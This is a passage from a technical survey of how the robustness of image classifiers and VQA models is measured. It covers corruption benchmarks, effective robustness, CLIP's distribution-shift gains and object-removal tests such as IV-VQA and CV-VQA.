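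The experiment by Reznik and colleagues, described earlier, tested more directly whether robust ImageNet classifiers divide images into classes as people do. A search made each picture by adjusting the inputs of an image generator until one classifier assigned high confidence to one class and a second classifier assigned high confidence to another. The pictures covered every ordered pair of eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, for each of the six pairings of four classifiers. Sixty people judged the pictures with no time limit and rated how confident they were.

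The four classifiers agreed with people only about half the time, even when the pictures were clear. On pictures where all ten viewers chose the same class, agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of other viewers matched about 93% of the time. A simulation showed that a classifier with human-like judgements could have scored at least 85.5% on pictures designed to target it, so the test's design didn't force each score to be near 50%.

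On pictures designed to divide the other classifiers, however, the same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the classifier the search targeted. The experiment still fits the same explanation: adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer near a training image, but doesn't directly show it where the answer should change. The experiment doesn't measure excessive invariance directly, because the pictures are not small alterations of photographs with known labels.

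### Corruptions that hide the object

A corruption rarely turns one object into another, but it can leave an image with no correct label, for example when fog completely hides a surfboard. A classifier can then match the original label only by guessing, perhaps from the parts of the beach that are still visible.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left out severity 5 of ImageNet-C in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image. They judged from the images' appearance that corruption at this level often hides the object and makes classification impractical, but they did not measure how many of the images people could recognise. CLIP's accuracy fell furthest at severity 5 in their tests, but that alone could not justify the exclusion, because a weak classifier's accuracy would also fall sharply on readable images.

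Dropping all severity 5 images is simple, but it probably discards many that are easy to read, since JPEG compression at severity 5 changes pixel values less than Gaussian noise does at severity 1. Keeping unreadable images lowers the highest score anyone could reach. If 40% of the severity 5 images under some corruption were unreadable and all the others were clear, a perfect observer who never guessed would average 92% over the five levels. A classifier that scored 88% would then be 4 points below the limit instead of 12.

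### Checking the labels and pairing the tests

The most direct check is to have several people label a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals. They need a "can't tell" option, and the sample should include some unaltered images to measure how often people disagree even without a change. The tester can then keep the original label where people still give it, replace it where they agree on a new one, and exclude unreadable images while reporting how many there were. A corruption test should repeat this check for each corruption and severity.

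The sample that raters label has to include images the standard score counts as correctly classified. Bartoldson and colleagues had only the failures labelled, which can reveal correct answers scored as wrong but misses wrong answers scored as correct. For example, if an altered image of a horse now shows a dog and the network still answers "horse", the standard score counts this as a success, so their raters would never have seen the image.

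Labels supplied by a program are a poor substitute for labels chosen by people. Rauter and colleagues trained a network further on 500 altered digits, using labels from the program that altered the digits, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. When ten people chose the labels instead, accuracy fell only to 95.0%.

A test made up only of harmless changes can't detect excessive invariance, even if the classifier labels every image correctly. Each test in which the answer should stay the same therefore needs to be paired with one in which it should change. If the task is to name the sports equipment in the beach photograph, the tester could blur one copy slightly and replace the surfboard with a kite in another. The classifier passes only if it answers "surfboard" for the first and "kite" for the second. If it labels a share $p$ of the blurred copies and a share $q$ of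 the copies with replaced objects correctly, the share of pairs it passes is between $p + q - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $p$ and $q$. A classifier that scores 96% on the blurred copies and 60% on the others passes at most 60% of the pairs, while one that scores 90% and 85% passes at least 75%, although the first does better on the blur test alone.

Jacobsen and colleagues use an artificial task to show why testing only for excessive sensitivity or only for excessive invariance is not enough. The classifier has to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. It ignores ten of the coordinates but is still right on nearly all ordinary test points. A point on the larger sphere can move along it, into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the smaller one. A point on the smaller sphere can move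 out to the larger one through the same coordinates without changing the classifier's answer. A test for excessive sensitivity finds only the errors for points that start on the larger sphere, and a test for excessive invariance finds only those for points that start on the smaller one.

The two changes in a pair should also be similar in size. If the harmless change is always faint and the one that alters the correct answer is always large, a classifier could pass by reacting only to the amount of change.

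## Whether the scores predict accuracy on unmodified photographs

The tests so far alter existing photographs, but people who deploy a classifier want to know how accurate it will be on new ones. For the ImageNet models available in 2020, robustness to corruptions and adversarial changes was a poor predictor of accuracy on most new photographs, once researchers controlled for accuracy on the standard test images. It was a better predictor for blurry photographs and drawings. Later models trained on web images lost much less accuracy on new photographs, apparently because their training images were more varied.

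### Test sets of new images

Each of the usual test sets differs from ImageNet in its own way:

- ImageNetV2: photographs collected by repeating the procedure for ImageNet's own test images
- ObjectNet: everyday objects that paid volunteers photographed against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet
- ImageNet-A: images from 200 ImageNet classes, kept only if a ResNet-50 misclassified them
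- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust: frames from videos, sorted into 30 and 24 broad classes

ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original ImageNet, yet *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on it. People do about equally well on both sets. However, part of the models' loss may come from how the new set was built. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis by Engstrom, Ilyas and others that found statistical biases in the set's construction and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for them.

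ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because it contains only images that one network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored little better on it than the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above that level, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Images that one network misclassifies are evidently not always hard for later ones.

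ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as cartoons, rather than just photographs of real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had paid workers confirm the class, and then had graduate students check every image. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to exclude paintings and drawings. As *CNS-Bench* points out, many of the renditions also change the object's shape or the perspective, so they differ from ordinary photographs in more than style.

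The video sets give two scores. The first is accuracy on a set of main frames, called anchors. The second counts an answer as correct only if the classifier is also right on every one of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people. This is a worst-case test, but the small changes come from real movement instead of a search for changes that cause errors.

### Effective and relative robustness

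A classifier may do well on new photographs because it copes with the differences or simply because it is a better classifier. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fit a curve to standard models, which are trained only on ImageNet and without any special attempt at robustness. The curve $\beta$ predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy $x$ on the ordinary one:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

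The fraction $x/(1-x)$ is the odds of a correct answer, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has beyond this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. We also need a baseline curve to calculate their effective robustness. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a correct answer halve for standard models, so $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$.

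| | Ordinary accuracy | Odds | Halved odds | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Second model | 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

The first model is more robust by this measure, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

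A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy. Relative robustness reveals this by comparing a model $f'$ with the model $f$ it was made from:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

If the first model was made by changing the training of a standard model with 88% ordinary accuracy, the curve predicts 78.6% accuracy for the standard model on the new photographs. The change would then have lowered accuracy on those photographs, giving it a relative robustness of −3.6 points. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive.

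### The comparison of 204 models

They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The paper lists 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data, although these groups add up to only 194. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions. Most of these were counted twice because the researchers used both the compressed ImageNet-C files and versions generated in memory. The synthetic tests also included four PGD attacks with small budgets, up to 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

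Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. Among standard models, the fit explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), 95% on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's less well.

Synthetic robustness added little to this prediction. Among the models with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for average performance under corruption and −0.05 for average performance under adversarial attack. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. A few individual models show how weak the relation is:

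| Model | ImageNet (%) | Corruptions, average (%) | PGD attacks, average (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 34 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | 27 | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 60.8 | 30 | 1.6 |
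| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | 31 | 2.1 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 17 points but its effective robustness by less than one point. The largest gains in effective robustness came from extra training data, but the network trained on 300 million images gained none. EfficientNet-L2, the best large model, still lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected loss of 8.6.

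### How far the low correlations go

The two correlations measure what a robustness score adds to ordinary accuracy. More accurate models tend to do better on both corrupted images and new photographs, so the model with the higher corruption score will often be the better choice for new photographs too, but its ordinary accuracy would usually have been enough to show that. Gu and others had earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 when they took ordinary accuracy into account and used more carefully checked videos.

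The scores also had little variation to predict, because almost every model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was between −1.4 and 2.1 points. The result therefore provides little evidence about models with much larger gains, which did not exist yet.

Averaging over corruptions hides some stronger correlations. Robustness to brightness correlated at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when the images came from the compressed files, but at only 0.34 when the program generated them in memory. For Gaussian noise, both figures were close to zero. In *CNS-Bench*, the ranking of models changed across seven levels of contrast, which is another reason to look beyond averages.

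Even a strong correlation would not show that training on a corruption helps on unmodified photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, practically the same as the −0.4 of a comparable network without this training. Another network, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost 1 point under such changes, while an ordinary network lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, however, the trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

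The correlation depends even more on the choice of new test set than on the choice of corruption. The next table shows correlations for all seven natural shifts. Its first row differs slightly from the figures above because the researchers also corrected the synthetic scores for ordinary accuracy.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
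|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Synthetic scores are nearly useless for predicting effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but moderately to strongly informative for video. The high correlations between adversarial scores and results on neighbouring video frames are plausible, because both tests are based on the worst of many small changes.

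### Where synthetic robustness carried over

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on those of YTBB-Robust. Robustness to artificial changes therefore transferred to natural ones, but the transfer was seldom useful. For the ResNet-50 versions, which can be compared directly with the original networks, average effective robustness was 4.3 and 3.9 points respectively, but average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training had lowered general accuracy so much that the original networks still did better on the video frames on average.

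Some simple kinds of corruption training passed both tests on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. Training on JPEG compression gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3. This may be partly because the frames come from YouTube videos, which are compressed. The same training did not help on ImageNetV2.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest case for synthetic methods. Their DeepAugment passes each training image through a network that normally compresses or sharpens pictures, after disturbing the network's internal calculations, so that the picture comes out distorted but recognisable. They tested it on ImageNet-R, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes:

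| Network | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| with ten times as much labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

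DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on ImageNet-R by more than ten percentage points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Adversarial training has the smallest difference between the two columns but the highest error in both.

Taori and colleagues added these models to their comparison and confirmed the gain. Effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 11.2 points for a larger ResNeXt-101. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network with layers that remove noise from its internal features did better still, with 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. However, DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

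Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. They conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

Their other two datasets don't support such a broad conclusion. One contains Google Street View photographs of shopfronts. A ResNet-50 trained on shops in North America misclassified 27.2% of new ones there and 56.7% in France. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing the camera hardly affected the error. The other dataset varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes in photographs, and no method improved results there by much more than expected from its gain on ordinary images.

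The two papers disagree mainly about which natural shift should count, and less about the measurements. Methods that disturb fine detail and texture seem to help when real images differ in those respects, as blurry photographs and paintings do. None of the evidence suggests that they help with unfamiliar shopfronts or a surfboard photographed from an odd angle.

### What CLIP changed

Most of the models in these comparisons were trained on ImageNet. CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned web images and could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. Fang and colleagues report that CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half the usual 12. Years of work on training methods had not reduced the loss by a comparable amount.

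CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To find out whether learning from text makes a model more robust, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and their text was no more robust than a standard classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels. They also trained a model on 15 million captioned photographs without a language model. It learned first from the images alone, then from class names that a simple text search found in the captions. This model was about as accurate as a model trained the way CLIP was.

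The number of images doesn't explain the gain either. Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the greater diversity of the training images, and that text matters mainly because it makes such images usable without consistent labels. Consistent with this, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on any of six large collections were the most robust to natural shifts, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs were not robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also found that changing the source of the training data could raise effective robustness.

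Part of CLIP's apparent advantage may come from how researchers measured it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that ImageNet is an unfair test of a model trained on other data. Suppose the first model in the example above learned from web photographs. Its 80% on ImageNet may understate its general ability, because its training data included fewer pictures of that kind. If it scored 90% on a test set from its own source, the same illustrative curve would predict 81.8% on the new photographs, and the model's effective robustness would change from +8.3 to −6.8 points.

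Shi and colleagues found this reversal in practice. With ImageNet as the ordinary test set, models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet. With a test set taken from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. The researchers therefore predict accuracy on the new photographs from both ordinary accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

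$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 once the prediction used both test sets. The gains of CLIP-like models also shrank. These models do lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2, but some of the difference arises because ImageNet models have an advantage on ImageNet from training on its data.

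### Whether similar training images explain CLIP's gains

Web collections may contain pictures much like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for near-copies of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. They found them for 3.1% of the images in the web collection LAION-400M and for 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-copies and 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

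In the 2023 retraining experiment described earlier, a web image counted as a close match if it was closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was. The table shows results from the version that removed close matches to any of six test sets, about 12 million of the 201 million training images. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
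|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Without the closest matches | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Accuracy on the three sets of new photographs hardly changed. It fell more on renditions and sketches, but the drop was much smaller than CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models. One of those models with similar ordinary accuracy would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches.

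The 2024 follow-up by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which tried to remove all drawings and other renditions, allows a comparison between photographs and renditions. Each model in the table had 57 million training images, and the figures are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions:

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
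| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered collection, but it had much less on renditions.

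The answer therefore depends on the test set. CLIP does well on drawings largely because it learned from drawings, but neither close matches nor renditions in the training data can explain its gains on new photographs. The variety of the web photographs is the most likely explanation, though neither experiment varied it directly. The comparison between web-trained models also largely avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues raise, because none of these models had a special advantage on ImageNet.

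These results also complicate the earlier evidence about extra data. Training a large ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram images reduced its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much larger reduction than DeepAugment achieved. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram has many artistic renditions, so the model may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-R.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

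Two studies compared synthetic and real corruptions for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) measured performance on ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in snow, fog and other bad conditions. Scores on synthetic snow correlated strongly with scores on the real scenes, but scores on synthetic fog and brightness correlated only weakly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that average scores on synthetic and real corruptions correlated strongly.

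The results for fog and brightness may be weak because ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, as explained earlier, and its brightness corruption makes images lighter, whereas photographs taken at night are darker.

The strong average correlation in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* between scores on synthetic corruptions and scores in real bad conditions supports using corruptions to choose between segmentation models. It does not show that a method which improves the synthetic score will improve the real one by a similar amount. A model that segments well in general will tend to score well on both, which is the problem that effective robustness was meant to solve. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* therefore goes too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for photographing real bad conditions.

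For web-trained classifiers, the size of the gaps between models can also differ between the two kinds of test. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models of the same size trained on different data. Their failure rates ranged from 6.3% to 9.5% on ImageNet-R, and from 13.2% to 25.8% on ImageNet-C at severity 3. The best and worst models were the same on both tests, but the middle two swapped places. With only four models, this is weak evidence that the tests rank models similarly, but it shows that a large difference on corrupted images can correspond to a small one on renditions.

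Adversarial robustness still does not seem to transfer well to unmodified photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP on difficult natural images, in classification, segmentation and question answering. The adversarially robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. This agrees with the negative relative robustness that Taori and colleagues found on video frames, though with different models and tasks.

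Methods developed for corrupted images can still help on natural shifts. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) presents a method that adapts CLIP continuously as it classifies a stream of test images. The paper tests the method on synthetic corruptions and on four of the natural test sets, which are still in regular use and also appear in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). The method was more accurate than its strongest competitor by 0.8 points on ImageNet-A, 0.7 on ImageNetV2, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. These are differences in plain accuracy, so they may reflect better classification in general as well as greater robustness.

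## Testing by removing irrelevant objects

Noise, rotations and small adversarial changes leave every object in the picture, so a classifier that relies on the person carrying a surfboard to label the image "surfboard" can pass all of these tests. They cannot show whether the classifier would still give that label if the person were removed. Painting out the person would usually change the image far more than standard limits on adversarial changes allow.

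In COCO's photographs, a classifier can often use people as a cue for other objects. Shetty and colleagues counted how often the dataset's 80 kinds of object appear together and found a person in at least 90% of the photographs with a surfboard. They suggest that classifiers overuse context when a small or difficult object often appears beside one that is easier to detect.

### What a removal test needs

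To remove an object, the tester has to:

1. decide which object is irrelevant to the question
2. mark its pixels with a mask
3. fill the gap with plausible content, usually by inpainting
4. check that the original answer is still correct for the finished image

Removing an irrelevant object takes more steps than adding noise. The tester has to choose an object that doesn't matter to the question, mask it and fill the gap, whereas the same noise suits almost any picture and any question. Each step can also go wrong. For example, when a person standing on sand is removed, a mask that follows the person's outline leaves their shadow behind, and the inpainting model may fill the gap with another person.

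In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) automated most of this procedure for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a photograph. They started from VQA v2, a dataset with 658,000 combinations of image, question and answer. Ten people had answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which all ten agreed. The photographs come from COCO, which already included object masks.

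To decide what is irrelevant, their program looks for objects that neither the question nor the answer mentions. A word list links everyday words to COCO's categories, so "man", "lady", "player" and "he" all count as "person". If $O_I$ is the set of categories in the image and $O_{QA}$ the set mentioned in the question and answer, the candidates for removal are

$$O_I \setminus O_{QA}$$

For a question about the colour of a surfboard, the person in the image is a candidate for removal. The word list is broad and matches both "food" and "fruit" to "donut". A false match only rules out a possible edit, but a missing synonym could lead the program to erase the object the question is about.

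The program then applies two limits. The largest example of the candidate object has to cover less than 10% of the image, because bigger holes are harder to fill convincingly. Its overlap with the objects in the question also has to be below 10%, where

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{target}} \cap M_{QA}|}{|M_{QA}|}$$

and $M_{\text{target}}$ and $M_{QA}$ are slightly enlarged masks of the object to be removed and the objects in the question. Suppose the surfboard's mask has 4,000 pixels. If the person's mask covers 300 of them, the overlap is 7.5% and the program may remove the person. If an arm around the board raises the number to 600, the overlap is 15% and the person stays. The test may therefore leave out many of the pictures in which person and board are closest together.

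If a candidate meets both limits, the program removes every object in its category and an inpainting network fills the holes. The test set is called IV-VQA, for "invariant", and has 108,239 edited image-question pairs. About 29% of the eligible test questions allowed no edit.

Three people checked 4,960 of the edited pairs. They saw the edited image, the question and the original answer, and said whether the answer was correct. All three said yes in 91% of cases, and at least one said no in about 4%. The sample came from edits that had changed at least one tested model's answer, so it does not show how often an edit made the original answer wrong without changing any model's answer. Because the checkers were shown the original answer, they may also have accepted some answers they would not have given themselves.

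The rule that unmentioned objects are irrelevant has exceptions that this check can miss. In one of the paper's examples, the program removes the ball from a sports field, and all three models change their answer to "tennis". People can still work out the original, correct answer from the field and the players. But the ball was evidence about the sport, so it was relevant in a way that the person is not to the colour of the surfboard.

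### How often the answers changed

Agarwal and colleagues tested three models of the time. CL joins an image network to a language network. SAAA adds attention, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others. SNMN breaks each question into smaller steps.

| | CL (%) | SAAA (%) | SNMN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Answers changed by the edit | 17.9 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
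| Correct to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong to correct | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

SAAA was the most accurate model but not the most stable. A model can become more accurate on ordinary photographs by relying on irrelevant objects that usually appear alongside the right answer. However, it is uncertain whether SAAA or SNMN is more stable. On a stricter set of edits with no overlap, SAAA changed 7.5% of its answers and SNMN 6.4%, but a second SNMN, trained with a lower learning rate, changed 8.1%. The second SNMN was also more accurate than the first, at 67.7%, so the more accurate model was again less stable.

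Most of the changes cancel out in the accuracy score. CL changed almost 18% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Agarwal and colleagues consider the gains especially revealing. The models choose from 3,000 possible answers, and CL was wrong on 39.8% of the original questions. If an edit merely made it choose at random, it would go from wrong to correct in

$$0.398 \times \frac{1}{3000} \approx 0.013\%$$

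of cases. The observed rate of 6.9% is more than 500 times as high. They conclude that CL had based these wrong answers on the object that they later removed. In one example, all three models name the colour of a balloon correctly only after a pink umbrella has gone.

The calculation exaggerates the contrast, because a slightly disturbed model does not choose evenly among 3,000 answers. On a yes-or-no question, almost any change to a wrong answer makes it correct. Some of the 6.9% could therefore come from uncertain answers that any small edit would have changed. A fairer baseline would be the rate after an edit of similar size that removes nothing important, but the study does not report this. The size of the removed object mattered little, which is some indirect evidence against editing traces as the main cause. CL went from correct to wrong on about 7% of questions when the object covered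 less than 1% of the image, and on 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%.

### Removing one of the objects to be counted

A model can also pass IV-VQA by not reacting to any changes, which is the excessive invariance discussed earlier. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a companion test, CV-VQA (for "covariant"), in which the edit changes the correct answer. They selected counting questions for which the number of COCO masks matched the human answer, then removed one counted object that covered less than 10% of the image and did not overlap with the others. A model that answers $n$ for the original should answer $n-1$ for the edited image.

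CL broke this rule on 81% of the edited images, SNMN on 79% and SAAA on 78%. These figures include images that the model had already miscounted before the edit, because the rule compares its two answers only with each other. The models counted correctly on 39% to 50% of the original questions. If they were equally accurate on the images chosen for editing, roughly 63% to 73% of their correct counts became wrong after the removal.

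Wrong answers that become correct are weaker evidence of reliance on context here, because a model that always answered "two" would become correct whenever a group of three lost a member, even though it would break the rule every time. Changes from wrong to correct made up 21% to 25% of the results.

Further training on CV-VQA images reduced the share of SAAA's counts that were inconsistent from 78% to 46%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original questions. However, the correct count in every edited image was one lower than in the original, so a network could learn to subtract one whenever it detected traces of inpainting. Adding IV-VQA images to the training makes this trick less useful, because they have the same traces but their answers do not change. With both kinds of image, SAAA's rate fell only to 53%. This smaller drop is consistent with the trick explaining part of the earlier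 gain, but the extra images may also have diluted the practice in counting.

### Classifiers and segmentation models

Shetty and colleagues removed objects from images to test a classifier that scores each of COCO's 80 categories separately, so it can report both a keyboard and a monitor in the same picture. They compared the edited images with each other instead of with the original. The score for "keyboard" should be higher when only the monitors are removed than when only the keyboard is removed. In one photograph, however, it was 1.99 without the monitors and 4.67 without the keyboard. Because both versions contain inpainting, editing traces are less likely to distort this comparison than one between an edited image and the original.

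In symbols, let $S_c$ be the classifier's score for category $c$, and let $I - j$ be image $I$ with object $j$ removed. The classifier fails on the image if

$$\min_{j \neq c} S_c(I - j) < S_c(I - c)$$

This happened in 34% of cases. Taking the minimum makes the test strict, because a picture with many other objects offers many chances to fail. Using the average over the other objects instead lowered the rate to 24%.

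The classifier could score well on ordinary accuracy for an object and still fail the removal test. For the computer mouse, its average precision was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but it failed the removal test on more than 90% of the images with a mouse. It did well by both measures on zebras, elephants and giraffes, which have a distinctive appearance.

The researchers also tested a segmentation model, UperNet. They scored each category by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. A category counted as affected if removing another object raised or lowered its IoU by more than a set threshold. Removing cars affected the road category in 21% of images and the sidewalk category in 22%. In one example, the model labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Removing an armchair tended to help the model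 label chairs and sofas.

To test whether the problem also occurs in unedited images, Shetty and colleagues compared street photographs with and without cars. The table gives the IoU for the standard model and for one trained partly on images with objects removed.

| Photographs | Road, standard | Road, trained with removals | Sidewalk, standard | Sidewalk, trained with removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
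| With cars (258) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars (149) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Both models do much worse on photographs without cars, perhaps partly because those scenes are harder in other ways. But training with removals raised the scores only on these photographs. Since both models were tested on the same photographs, this suggests that part of the standard model's difficulty came from the missing cars. The test photographs were not inpainted, so editing traces in them cannot explain the difference.

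### Adding an object instead

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them into others. They moved each pasted object across the picture and ran an object detector at every position. The detector sometimes missed an elephant in a living room and once labelled it a chair. With the elephant in some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

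For 29 images, the researchers compared the boxes around the original objects before and after the insertion, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of positions where the pasted object touched none of the original boxes, so much of the effect came from the pasted object covering something. The score fell below 0.99, which even a tiny shift in a box can cause, at 75.6% of all positions and 22.4% of those where the pasted object touched no original box.

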